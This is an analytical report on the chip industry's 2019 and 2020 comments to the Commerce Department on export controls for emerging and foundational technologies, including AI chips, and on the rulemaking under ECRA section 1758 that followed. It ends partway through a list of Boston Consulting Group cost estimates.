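# The Semiconductor Industry Association's 2019 comments on emerging-technology export controls, and the foundational-technology rulemaking that followed

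## What did the Commerce Department ask in November 2018, and why did it matter for chips and AI?

On 10 January 2019 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2019), or SIA, the US chip industry's trade association, sent the Commerce Department a 31-page filing on how the government should choose the "emerging technologies" that need an export licence. The filing set out the terms on which the industry would accept new restrictions, before the large chip controls of the 2020s. The industry's main concern is still in dispute: whether the United States should restrict technology alone or only with other producing countries. In April 2026 the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) urged a yes vote on a bill that would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers of chipmaking tools 150 days to match US restrictions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a group of export control bills the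 same week, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026).

### How US export controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rules cover almost all US exports, but few shipments need a licence. In 2019, about 97% of exports by value fell under the EAR, 13.7% were items on the Commerce Control List, and 0.4%, worth $6.3 billion, went out under a licence, according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a Congressional Research Service report (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021).

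The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Control List (CCL)* names the items that may need a licence. It has ten categories, each with five product groups: equipment and components, test and production equipment, materials, software, and technology. Each entry has a classification number, or ECCN. In 3E001, which covers technology for developing or producing certain commercial chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the E for technology. Each entry also gives the reason for the control. Whether a shipment needs a licence then depends on where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it.

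An item that falls under the EAR but has no entry on the list is classified as EAR99. Most commercial products are EAR99, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) page *Export Control Classification Number (ECCN)*, and companies can generally export them without a licence unless they are going to an embargoed country or a party of concern, or are meant for a prohibited use. Moving a technology from EAR99 to its own entry can therefore affect a company's business substantially, even though refusals are rare. BIS denied just over 1% of the roughly 33,000 applications for tangible items it reviewed in 2019, though Fergusson and colleagues caution that exporters who expect a refusal may never apply.

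The law divides items into commodities, software and technology. Commodities are physical goods, such as a finished processor. Technology is information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item", such as a circuit layout or the settings for a manufacturing step. Congress ordered a search for emerging and foundational *technologies*, and SIA read that order as leaving out the chips themselves.

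Technology can also count as exported without leaving the country. When a company shares controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats the release as a "deemed export", a term explained in its *Deemed exports*. The company needs a licence if it would need one to send the same information to that person's country. Permanent residents and naturalised citizens are exempt. Chip companies recruit engineers from many countries, so a control on technology can determine who may work on a project. About 44% of the deemed-export licences that BIS reviewed in 2019 concerned Chinese nationals.

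Most entries on the Commerce Control List follow lists that the United States has agreed on with other governments in four export control regimes. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which had 42 members in 2021, is the regime for conventional arms and general dual-use goods. Membership is voluntary, and no member can block another's exports. A control that all members of a regime adopt is multilateral, one that a small group of producing countries adopts is plurilateral, and one that the United States imposes alone is unilateral. Washington can impose a unilateral control quickly, but if a foreign supplier offers a comparable product, the buyer can get it there and the US company loses the sale. Congress has told the government to consider this problem, known as foreign availability, since 1969. In a 2018 statement of policy, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, Congress wrote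 that multilateral controls are "most effective", while unilateral controls on items widely available abroad are generally "less effective" and should serve only specific national security and foreign policy interests.

### Section 1758, step by step

That statement of policy comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which became law on 13 August 2018. The previous export control statute had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had kept the system running under emergency powers. ECRA gave the system a permanent legal basis and largely kept the existing rules. The main change for technology companies was section 1758 (50 U.S.C. § 4817). Congress did not define "emerging" or "foundational" in that section.

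The section begins with identification. The President must set up "a regular, ongoing interagency process" with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. The agencies look for technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States" and that the government does not already class as critical under existing lists. They draw on public and classified information, on what CFIUS (the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States) learns from its cases, and on advisory committees. They must also "take into account":

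- "the development of emerging and foundational technologies in foreign countries";
- the effect that controls "may have on the development of such technologies in the United States";
- the effectiveness of controls in "limiting the proliferation of emerging and foundational technologies to foreign countries".

Congress did not say how much weight each factor carries or set a threshold for imposing a control. If a Japanese company already has a comparable technology, the agencies must consider that fact, but the wording does not forbid them from imposing the control anyway. The main legal issue in SIA's filing is how far the factors limit BIS.

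The process must include public notice and comment. Once the agencies have identified a technology, the Secretary of Commerce "shall establish appropriate controls" on it. These can include interim controls, such as telling one company that it needs a licence. The Secretary decides how strict the controls are, but must at least require a licence for exports to any country under a US embargo, "including an arms embargo". China is under such an embargo, as Fergusson and colleagues point out, so identifying a technology would normally mean requiring a licence to export it to China.

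Some exceptions suit the chip business. The Secretary may, but need not, require a licence when a company sells a finished item and the technology that goes with it, if it generally offers both to its customers. The same applies to contributions to industry standards bodies.

In the last step, the Secretary of State "shall propose" adding each identified technology to the relevant multilateral regime's list. If the regime has not added it within three years of the proposal, the head of the responsible agency "may determine whether national security concerns warrant the continuation of unilateral export controls". The clause permits this review but does not automatically end a unilateral control.

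### The bargain behind the law

Section 1758 grew out of a dispute about foreign investment. CFIUS reviews foreign investments in US companies for security risks. In November 2017, Senator John Cornyn introduced the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) to widen the committee's powers. Hanke (2021), who worked on the drafting as a member of Cornyn's staff, described what followed in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*.

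By his account, the bill was meant to close two gaps. US companies were forming joint ventures in China and handing over manufacturing know-how without any acquisition that CFIUS could review. Chinese-backed investors were also buying minority stakes in young American technology companies, which gave them access to the technology without control of the company. The original bill would have brought some of these joint ventures under CFIUS, but companies with large operations in China fought the provision and the sponsors dropped it. Congress instead gave the Commerce Department a mandate, which moved from FIRRMA into ECRA during final House-Senate negotiations and became section 1758.

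The two undefined terms, "emerging" and "foundational," come from the same history. "Emerging" technologies were the cutting-edge work of start-ups and other small companies. "Foundational" technologies, according to Hanke, were mature ones that the export control system had already downgraded as less sensitive, although US companies still held valuable know-how in them. His example is older generations of semiconductors, so chips were one of the reasons for the foundational category from the beginning.

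Representative Michael McCaul described the same trade in the House Foreign Affairs Committee statement *McCaul on BIS Decision to Change Terminology, Dodge Statutory Responsibility*. He said the compromise dropped CFIUS jurisdiction over outbound joint ventures "in exchange for" BIS identifying and controlling the technologies.

Both men took part in the events they describe, and both were complaining at the time that BIS had not done its part. Hanke, who reports the companies' lobbying, had been on the other side of it. He also describes unilateral controls as "limited to a three-year period", a limit that is not in the enacted text. But documents from 2018 support the outline of these accounts. The House export control bill as introduced, printed in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2018), had a section on "emerging critical technologies" but no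 companion category of foundational ones. A law firm, CM Trade Law, wrote in *America First Moves to Export Controls* (2018) that the bill's fate appeared to depend on CFIUS reform. After enactment, Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) also described the new mandate as part of the larger effort to reform CFIUS.

The final law kept the link to investment. FIRRMA extended CFIUS review to some minority investments, but in the technology sector only where the US company works with a "critical technology", and Congress added emerging and foundational technologies to that definition. The Senate had wanted to let CFIUS name further technologies itself, but House negotiators gave that choice to Commerce alone. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Invites Comment on Identifying Emerging Technologies Subject to New Export Controls* (2018) explained to the law firm's clients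 that a company whose technology BIS designated would need licences for some exports, and that some of its foreign investors might have to file a declaration with CFIUS at least 45 days before closing a deal.

Edward Royce, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee and sponsored the export control bill, said in April 2018 that the bill closed gaps through which "artificial intelligence and advanced semiconductors" could reach potential adversaries such as Beijing. Before the House voted on FIRRMA, he listed AI first among the technologies that the new authority would cover, according to his prepared remarks in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *House Protects U.S. National Security, Economic Prosperity*.

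### The notice of 19 November 2018

On 19 November 2018, three months after ECRA became law, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* in the Federal Register (83 FR 58201, docket BIS-2018-0024). It was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency asks for views before it drafts a rule. BIS proposed no controls in the notice, but expected it to lead to proposed rules that would add entries to the Commerce Control List. The public could comment again on those proposed rules.

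BIS named fourteen "representative" categories in which it would look for specific technologies. Three of them bear directly on chips and AI:

| Category | Examples BIS gave |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | AI chipsets; AI cloud technologies; deep learning and other neural networks; reinforcement learning; genetic algorithms; computer vision; speech recognition; language tasks such as machine translation; planning tasks such as scheduling; expert systems; deepfakes and other manipulated audio or video |
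| Microprocessor technology | Systems-on-chip; stacked memory on chip |
| Advanced computing technology | Memory-centric logic |

The other eleven were biotechnology, navigation and timing, data analytics, quantum technology, logistics, 3D printing, robotics, brain-computer interfaces, hypersonics, advanced materials and surveillance. Many of these also depend on chips, so the industry had an interest in much of the list, not just the entries that name its products.

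A system-on-chip puts most of a computer's functions on one piece of silicon, as in a phone. Stacked memory generally means layers of memory cells or chips on top of one another, and memory-centric logic refers to designs that compute close to where data is stored. BIS defined none of these terms, and SIA replied that "stacked memory on chip" was not a standard industry term. BIS also gave no performance thresholds, although existing controls on microprocessors rely on parameters such as processing speed. The AI entries are broader still, naming whole fields of research with examples as ordinary as machine translation and scheduling. BIS proposed to search these categories for technologies to control, not to require licenses for everything in them, but a company reading the list could not tell which of its projects might be affected.

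BIS did not seek to control anything outside the EAR, such as "fundamental research", or to change controls on technology already described on the list. Openly published AI research therefore stayed outside the EAR. The exercise could change the rules for unpublished know-how that companies could at the time send to most of the world, including China, without a licence unless the end use or recipient was restricted.

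BIS put seven questions to the public:

1. How should it define emerging technology?
2. By what criteria should it pick out specific technologies within the categories?
3. What sources could help to identify them?
4. Which other categories deserve review?
5. How far has development come in the United States and in other countries?
6. How would controls affect US technological leadership?
7. What other approaches are there, and at what stage of development does a technology warrant control?

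The fifth and sixth questions correspond to two of the factors in section 1758. BIS did not ask directly about the remaining factor, whether a control would keep a technology from spreading, although it said it was looking for technologies on which "effective controls" were possible. BIS also varied the wording of the test, referring in some places to technologies "essential" to national security, the statutory term, and in several of the questions to technologies merely "important" to it.

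BIS left foundational technologies for a separate notice, which it did not publish until August 2020. In November 2018, its only question about them was whether to treat emerging and foundational technologies as separate types.

The public originally had 30 days to comment, until 19 December 2018. On 28 November the Semiconductor Industry Association (2018) and thirteen other business associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, asked in a joint letter for 90 days. They wrote that 30 days was too short to research and prepare responses on such a range of technologies. On 14 December the Bureau of Industry and Security, citing requests from members of the public, published an extension to 10 January 2019, which brought the comment period to 52 days.

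BIS received more than 200 comments, by Hanke's count. Intel warned that controls on a technology still in development could slow that development, as Roberts, a policy director at the company, later summarized. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) discussed AI in its *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019), stressing both the technology's economic value and its uses in intelligence and cybersecurity. CSET's letter and SIA's filing are both dated 10 January, the final day for comments.

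## What did SIA ask for, and how well does its argument hold?

The Semiconductor Industry Association supported the search for emerging technologies on condition that BIS kept to the standards in ECRA, and much of its filing concerns what those standards require. SIA admitted that it was setting a high bar, but described its tests as "no more than a distillation of the relevant standards in ECRA" and their implications. If that is correct, BIS had little choice but to apply them. Otherwise, they are policy proposals from an industry with sales at stake, and BIS was free to weigh them against other considerations.

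### The proposed definition

Congress had left "emerging" undefined, so SIA drafted a definition for the EAR. It covers only specific, core technologies that are still in development, which in the EAR means any stage before serial production, and that BIS has shown to be essential to national security. Each technology must also meet four conditions:

1. It is necessary for developing specific and identifiable conventional weapons, weapons of mass destruction, intelligence applications or terrorist applications.
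2. It would give the United States a specific and identifiable military or intelligence advantage.
3. It is not available in foreign countries, and nobody is developing it there.
4. No existing multilateral control covers it.

Even then, BIS could not treat the technology as emerging if a unilateral control on it would:

- harm US research on that technology;
- fail to stop countries of concern from developing it themselves or getting something comparable from a third country;
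- take effect before BIS had fully considered the impact on the US economy;
- be of a kind that the other members of the multilateral regimes would probably reject, or that does not fit the regimes' standards;
- apply to know-how for producing an item, or for using an item already in production.

SIA added a note that the definition governs BIS when it decides what to put on the Commerce Control List. Exporters would not have to judge for themselves whether a technology was emerging.

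Stacked memory, one of BIS's examples, shows how the definition would work. SIA said that memory manufacturers inside and outside the United States already have the technology to design and produce it, and its appendix lists Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea under "Memory". Stacked memory therefore fails the third condition, however useful it might be to a foreign military. It would probably fall under the second exclusion too, because a buyer turned away by an American supplier could try a Korean one.

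Memory that both American and Korean companies make is a good candidate for a joint control, but under SIA's definition BIS would never identify it, so the State Department would have no duty to propose it to the multilateral regimes. SIA answered that the regimes should handle such items through their ordinary list revisions.

### What SIA wanted BIS to do

For each technology, SIA wanted BIS to explain why the technology was essential, which military or intelligence application the control addressed, why the control would work without harming research, and what it would cost the economy (comments 3, 4 and 8). The reason was partly practical, since companies do not see threat assessments and cannot say much about a control until the government names the threat. SIA also argued that the set of technologies not already controlled "must, by definition, be very small". US munitions rules cover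 technical data for weapons from the earliest stages of development, and the EAR cover technology for military items and for some commercial chips.

That last step is weak. The existing rules start from a known military item or a listed dual-use one. The Bureau of Industry and Security was looking for technologies that might be missing from the lists because nobody had yet evaluated their effect on national security, and it is unclear how many of those there are.

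SIA also asked the government not to use export controls as a tool of trade or industrial policy, or even to give that impression (comment 5). It wanted unilateral controls only on technologies exclusive to the United States (comment 6), and it suggested identifying these by asking companies which foreign competitor could take over their orders. Chip buyers often want two suppliers in different countries, so an American company may know who its rival is without having seen the rival's designs.

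SIA wanted BIS to give "great weight" to what companies report about harm to domestic research, and to refute those reports "with specificity" if it imposed a control anyway (comment 7). Companies know their own markets best, but they also stand to lose sales under the controls. SIA also requested a channel for confidential comments (comment 13), which would protect trade secrets but could keep outsiders from checking the companies' claims.

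SIA's requests about timing would restrict BIS the most. SIA asked BIS to delay any new control until the relevant multilateral regime had listed the same technology (comment 10). If BIS did act alone, it should propose the control to the regime at the next opportunity and withdraw it after three years without agreement, unless it could show a compelling reason to keep it (comment 11). Comment 10 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the filing. A technology that met SIA's definition would be essential to national security and available only in the United States, yet BIS would have to leave it uncontrolled while other governments deliberated. That delay would also be hard to reconcile with comment 14, which asks BIS to impose controls that meet ECRA's standards "as quickly as possible".

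SIA preferred measures aimed at particular transactions and buyers over industry-wide listings (comments 15.B and 15.C). BIS can send an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports, or add a foreign company to the Entity List, which names parties that raise security or foreign policy concerns. SIA's example was surveillance technology, which usually relies on the same chips as harmless commercial products. Controlling the user would avoid restricting those products along with the surveillance technology, as a control on the chip would.

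Finally, SIA wanted exemptions for transfers between a company and its foreign affiliates, and for full-time foreign employees in the United States (comment 15.F). It reasoned that Congress was worried about what other countries might do with the technology, not about transfers inside American companies. SIA accepted that affiliate transfers would still need the licences that section 1758 requires for embargoed destinations. It stated no such limit for employees, although Chinese nationals account for a large share of deemed-export licences. BIS may write exceptions into its rules, so the request was lawful. But SIA did not address a clause in the U.S. Code that directs the President to impose controls regardless of the type of transaction, and that lists an "inter-company arrangement" as an example.

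### Does section 1758 cover chips at all?

One of SIA's legal arguments would have excluded finished chips from controls under section 1758. The section requires controls only on "technology", and SIA argued that this category does not overlap with commodities or software. On this reading, BIS could use section 1758 to control the design of an AI chip, but not the chip itself or the software that runs on it.

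The exceptions in section 1758 give this reading some support that SIA did not mention. There, Congress distinguished the sale of "a finished item" from the provision of "associated technology", as if they were separate things. But the U.S. Code's definition of technology only "includes" know-how, and "includes" usually leaves room for more. BIS had also put "AI chipsets" and "Systems-on-Chip" on its list of technology categories, although it may have meant the know-how behind them.

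SIA's reading is plausible, but it would protect chips less than it seems to. SIA acknowledged that ECRA separately gives the government authority over commodities and software. If chips fall outside section 1758, BIS can still control them under that authority, without the notice, the comment period and the three factors that section 1758 requires.

### Is the rest only a distillation of the statute?

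Some of it is. Congress did write "essential to the national security", and it did exclude technologies that existing lists already class as critical. Elsewhere, SIA's version is stricter than the text:

| Subject | Section 1758 | SIA's version |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign development, harm to US research, effectiveness | Agencies must "take into account" all three | Each can rule a technology out |
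| When controls begin | Commerce "shall establish appropriate controls", including interim ones | BIS waits until a regime has listed the technology |
| The regimes' role | State "shall propose" the technology to them | Their members must be likely to accept the control, and must agree before it starts |
| Three years without agreement | The agency "may determine" whether security warrants continuing | The control lapses unless BIS justifies it |

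The first row matters most. An agency that only has to take harm to research into account can accept a small loss in return for a large gain in security, but under SIA's definition any harm to research is disqualifying. SIA's own public summary was milder. That statement, reposted by the trade site Semiconductor Digest as *SIA files comments on “emerging” technologies*, called on BIS "to carefully consider each of the factors", which is close to what Congress wrote.

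Comment 10 conflicts with ECRA's text more directly. The three-year clause concerns "the continuation of unilateral export controls", and a control can continue only if it is already in force. Congress therefore expected BIS to act before the regimes did, at least in some cases. SIA conceded that ECRA does not prohibit unilateral controls and worded comment 10 as a request.

SIA also tightened the language of BIS's notice. BIS had offered weapons uses or a military advantage as examples of what makes a technology essential, and had written that a technology "could" provide that advantage. SIA required both and changed "could" to "would", so a technology that might help terrorists but gives the US military no advantage would fail its test. The exclusion for production know-how has no counterpart in section 1758 either, and the statute's definition of technology expressly includes information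 for production and use.

SIA's best reply comes from ECRA's statement of policy in the U.S. Code. Congress wrote that controls should be imposed "only after full consideration" of their effect on the US economy, and "only to the extent necessary". Agencies must apply what they learn about competitiveness "to avoid negatively affecting" US technological leadership. SIA did not cite paragraph 11, which would have helped it most. Under that paragraph, the government may use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the preceding ten paragraphs. This makes the policy statements more than a preamble and supports SIA's demand that BIS show its economic analysis.

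But "all of the objectives" includes some that weigh against SIA's argument. Paragraph 2 lists preserving US military superiority and protecting human rights among the purposes of controls. Under paragraph 10, the search for emerging technologies should be "in addition to" the usual work on the multilateral lists, which is hard to reconcile with waiting for those lists to change. Paragraph 6, the main text against unilateral controls, concerns items "widely available from foreign sources", but SIA's third condition would exclude from control even a technology that a single foreign laboratory was still developing.

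SIA's claim that BIS "bears the burden" of proof would also be hard to enforce in court. The U.S. Code exempts most functions under ECRA from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) that govern rulemaking and judicial review. Section 1758 has its own comment requirement, but a company that thought BIS had not justified a control could not bring the usual suit under the APA. Congress relied mainly on its own oversight to check BIS, including advance notice to two committees of proposed changes to the EAR and the reasons for them.

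### The evidence in the filing

SIA argued that foreign sales pay for much of the chip industry's research, so a control that cuts those sales would also cut the research it is meant to protect. It said that US-headquartered companies have about half of the world chip market and that the industry spends an average of 18% of its revenue on research and development. The argument is reasonable, but SIA gave no source for either figure and did not estimate how much revenue any control would cost. It did cite a January 2017 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for the view that unilateral action is "increasingly ineffective" in a globalized chip industry.

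SIA's claim that foreign customers were already avoiding American parts rests on reports from its members. It said some multinational customers were "designing out" US chips because they feared that American suppliers would become unreliable. SIA named no customer, product or amount. It also acknowledged that some of this may have happened "for reasons unrelated to export control concerns".

Appendix A, which lists foreign developers, is easier to check. Its main list of AI chip makers has nine companies: Huawei, Horizon Robotics, iFlytek, Hikvision and Cambricon in China, Imagination Technologies and Graphcore in Britain, and Renesas and Toshiba in Japan. A second list covers start-ups and includes Kneron, which SIA labels as American. A third list has eleven entries for systems-on-chip. All but one of these entries are Chinese, and one company is listed twice.

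The appendix shows that many foreign companies were working on AI chips by early 2019, but not that their products matched American ones. Most entries are a company name and a website link, with no performance figures. SIA headed both AI lists "mostly inference play", meaning that most of the chips were for running finished AI models rather than training new ones, which takes far more computing power. Only Huawei's Ascend processors are labeled "both training and inference". SIA had a fair case that a unilateral control on inference chips would achieve little, but for chips that train large models, the appendix names only one competitor and does not compare its products with American ones.

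### The satellite precedent

SIA ended with a historical warning. In the late 1990s, after an apparent export violation involving satellite technology, Congress put all commercial satellites and their parts under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the same strict rules that apply to weapons. Citing a 2011 government study, SIA wrote that this "helped speed" a significant loss of world market share.

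The final version of that study, the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), supports much of the argument. The departments found that the rules put US manufacturers at a "distinct competitive disadvantage" and had encouraged foreign companies to build "ITAR-free" satellites without American parts. The rules also created a lot of paperwork for little security. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 partner countries, approved 95.7% without conditions, and denied or returned 0.3%. But the departments' findings include no figure for lost market share, and they wanted a presumption of denial for sales to China, even for a European satellite with a single specially designed American connector.

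The size of the loss is in dispute. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) reports that the US share of satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, then recovered to 69% in 2013, while the strict rules were still in force. Hoffner attributes much of the decline to the dot-com crash. The paper also points out that the industry records revenue in the year of launch, so many satellites counted in 1996–98 had been ordered years earlier, under the old weapons rules. The Foreign Service Journal (2025), which clearly uses a different measure, gives a steeper fall, from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005, with a recovery to about 50% that it attributes to other policies.

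However, in a government survey that Hoffner cites, 257 respondents, or 22.5%, said that US rules had led foreign organizations to design out or avoid American space products. The satellite case is therefore good evidence that customers behave as SIA's members described, but weaker evidence that this does lasting damage. It also involved blanket rules that covered allies and rivals alike, which BIS had not proposed for chips. Critics of chip controls still use the example. CEPA's *H200*, a think-tank commentary, describes how foreign manufacturers won customers by advertising satellites as "ITAR-free".

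SIA's argument also depends on the satellite controls having failed at their purpose. CSET's later study, *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, concludes that those controls delayed rivals but could not stop them permanently, and that such controls work best where production is concentrated in a few places. Whether a delay is worth the cost depends on the technology, but SIA's pass-or-fail conditions don't allow for that judgement.

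Multilateral controls, which SIA preferred, also have problems. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) studies CoCom, the Cold War regime through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. It finds that the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies and that disputes over the controls disrupted US alliances. It also judges that conditions for cooperation were better then than they are now. A multilateral control may still be better than a unilateral one, but SIA did not account for the drawbacks of waiting for it.

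### What CSET told BIS on the same day

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, did not sell chips, so its agreement with SIA on several points carries some weight. It advised BIS against controls on AI chips, arguing that they would push other countries to build their own industries. It cited a US refusal to let Intel ship Xeon processors for a Chinese supercomputer. China used locally designed processors instead, and the machine, Sunway TaihuLight, was the world's fastest for two years. According to CSET, Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Chinese chip designers gained the money and the experience.

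CSET also opposed most controls on AI software. SIA argued that software was outside section 1758, while CSET argued that controls would not work because software is easy to copy or steal and nobody could write a clear legal list of the algorithms, model weights and datasets that make up "AI". Both worried that controls would drive foreign researchers away from American employers. Both also thought controls on particular users could be appropriate. CSET wanted these for components of automated censorship and for biometric technologies that governments can use for mass surveillance.

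SIA and CSET differed on what BIS should control instead. SIA proposed no technology for a new listing. CSET recommended controls on the equipment used to make AI chips, though BIS had not named that equipment in its notice. The machines are large, fragile and hard to copy, and one set of the latest lithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, cost $120 million. US companies had 47% of the world market, Japanese companies 30% and Dutch companies just over 17%. According to CSET, the equipment was so difficult to produce that existing controls had not led buyers to develop their own.

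CSET's recommendation would fail SIA's test for two reasons: a lithography machine is a commodity, not "technology", and Japanese and Dutch companies also sell chipmaking equipment. SIA considered foreign suppliers a reason to keep a product off the list, while CSET saw an advantage in the few suppliers all being in democratic countries, whose governments Washington could hope to persuade.

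## What became of the foundational-technology rulemaking?

In August 2020, BIS asked the public how to define foundational technology, but it never adopted a definition. In May 2022, it stopped sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational". Between those dates, SIA filed a second, longer set of comments, and critics in Washington accused the Commerce Department of ignoring its mandate.

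### The notice of August 2020

On 27 August 2020, two years after ECRA became law, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies*, a two-page request for comments (85 FR 52934, docket BIS-2020-0029). BIS gave no list of categories this time. It planned to re-examine items that already fell under the EAR but generally needed no licence for China. These included EAR99 items and entries on the Commerce Control List that carry only anti-terrorism controls, which apply to a handful of countries.

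BIS named semiconductor manufacturing equipment and its software tools, lasers, sensors and underwater systems as possible candidates. It wrote that many of these could be tied to "indigenous military innovation efforts in China, Russia or Venezuela". Exporters already needed a licence to send such items to military users or for military uses in those countries. Stricter controls on the items themselves could extend that requirement to civilian buyers, including commercial chip factories in China. In 2019, CSET had recommended controls on chipmaking equipment.

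BIS described foundational technologies as ones that might need tighter controls because some current or possible use threatens national security. Most mature industrial technologies have some potential military application, so this description ruled out very little. BIS also wrote that the term would include commodities and software, contrary to SIA's reading of section 1758, but gave no legal argument for including them.

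In 2019 SIA had asked how a common technology could meet the tests in section 1758. If many foreign companies already have it, a US control will not keep it from spreading. BIS repeated the three statutory factors in the notice but did not explain how a common technology could satisfy them. The closest it came was to say it was interested in technologies that foreign buyers had tried to obtain illegally, because such attempts "may demonstrate some level of dependency on U.S. technologies". A buyer who risks smuggling a part may have no good substitute, or may want it only because an existing system was designed around it.

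BIS could have given a better answer by arguing that a control on a widely used technology can work if only a few countries supply it and all of them adopt the control. Chipmaking equipment, for example, is widely used but comes from very few suppliers. SIA itself described foundational technologies as widely available "even if there are a small number of suppliers".

### What was new in SIA's second filing

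The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) submitted 26 comments on 9 November 2020. Many repeated its 2019 filing, because SIA considered the statutory standards for emerging and foundational technologies identical. SIA accepted that chips are "foundational" in the ordinary sense but opposed designating them as a general category.

SIA's main legal objection was that BIS had included commodities and software (comment 6). It repeated its 2019 argument that section 1758 covers only "technology", citing ten provisions that mention only technology, and again accepted that BIS could control commodities and software under other parts of ECRA. The dispute was therefore about which procedure BIS had to follow and what counted as a "critical technology" for CFIUS, because everything BIS identifies under section 1758 counts as one.

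In case BIS kept to its position, SIA drafted a fallback definition that covers "items" instead of "technologies" (comment 7.b). The change would have made little difference to most chip products. Both versions exclude anything available or under development in a foreign country, so neither covers a chipmaking tool with a Japanese or Dutch equivalent.

SIA described foundational technologies as "basic, applied, and generally widely available", but it would have let BIS identify only those that no foreign country has or is developing. Hardly anything could meet both descriptions. SIA defended this condition by arguing that Congress disfavoured unilateral controls and that widely available items belonged in the multilateral regimes. That is a fair account of ECRA's policy statement, but the condition would leave almost no technologies for the foundational half of section 1758 to cover, although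 Congress had ordered Commerce to control foundational technologies.

In other respects SIA had softened its terms since 2019:

| Subject | January 2019 | November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Military test | A specific weapons, intelligence or terrorist use, and also a US military or intelligence advantage | A weapons, intelligence or terrorist use, or support for military innovation in China, Russia or Venezuela, or illicit procurement that may show dependence on US technology |
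| Production know-how | Excluded | Included if it meets the other conditions |
| Controls before other countries agree | BIS waits for a multilateral regime | BIS waits for a regime or a smaller group of countries, except in an emergency |

The new military test came largely from BIS's notice. The emergency exception partly resolved a conflict in the earlier filing, in which SIA had wanted BIS to wait even when a technology was essential to security and available only in the United States.

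SIA also raised a practical problem (comment 26) that is more serious for mature technology, because companies may have shared it with foreign plants and employees years earlier, when no licence was needed. SIA asked BIS to explain in any proposed rule how companies should handle technology that was already abroad or in foreign hands when a control took effect.

### The plan for a smaller group of countries

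SIA's most useful addition was a way to act without waiting for a full regime (comment 13). It recognized that the regimes were slow, partly because they needed agreement from members that did not produce the technologies in question. It proposed that the United States should:

1. Write unclassified accounts of the threats that new controls are meant to address.
2. Present them to the governments of chip-producing countries, which "must include" Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom.
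3. Work out a common understanding of those threats.
4. Have technical experts from each country, with help from industry, identify specific items that the regimes do not cover.
5. Take the resulting list to the Wassenaar Arrangement for a vote ahead of its December meeting.
6. If that fails or is too slow, help each country in the group get the legal authority to impose matching controls on items, uses and users.
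7. Share information about licence applications, so that no member approves a sale that another has refused.

The sixth step addresses the problem that a government may agree with Washington about a threat but have no legal power to restrict an item that no regime has listed.

Along with the plan, SIA made a suggestion about the regimes (comment 17). Wassenaar was founded to prevent destabilizing accumulations of arms and related goods. SIA warned that a control with a different security purpose would stay unilateral unless the members changed Wassenaar's purpose, as they had when they expanded it to cover terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

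SIA opposed "artificial deadlines" after which the United States would act alone. It argued that allies would then wait and let their own companies take the sales that American ones had to give up. But an ally whose companies profit from selling to China has little reason to hurry in open-ended talks either, and SIA did not say what would end such talks. By contrast, the bill that FDD Action supported in April 2026 sets a 150-day limit for suppliers of chipmaking tools.

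### Subsidies and the Boston Consulting Group figures

In the first part of the filing, SIA largely argues for subsidies. It called for a "run faster" strategy, in which the government would put more effort into strengthening the US industry than into holding others back, except where an item had a clear military, intelligence or proliferation use. At the time, Congress was considering the CHIPS for America Act, which would have offered incentives for domestic chip manufacturing.

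SIA reported that US-based companies made 48% of the world's chip sales, but factories in the United States had only 12% of manufacturing capacity, down from 37% in 1990. Building and running a new factory for ten years cost about 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and SIA attributed 40–70% of the gap to foreign government incentives. It estimated that $50 billion in federal funding would attract nearly a quarter of the new global capacity not yet in development to the United States, compared with 6% if no action were taken. These figures came from a study that SIA had sponsored, according to its filing.

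They help make the case for subsidies but have limited bearing on whether BIS should control a particular technology. A factory in Arizona makes American supply safer without slowing a foreign military's access to equipment. SIA came closer to BIS's concern when it discussed chipmaking tools (comment 9). It acknowledged that tighter controls could slow the growth of a Chinese chip industry "in the short and medium term". But if the United States acted alone, foreign toolmakers would gain business and China would have more reason to develop its own machines. BIS would have had to weigh a temporary delay against those drawbacks. SIA's definition would have ruled out the control whenever a foreign equivalent existed.

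For the cost of unilateral controls, SIA relied on the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. It cited two of the firm's estimates:

- Foreign competitors could immediately replace at least 73% of US semiconductors.
- Blanket controls on all chip sales to China would cost US companies nearly $83 billion a year.

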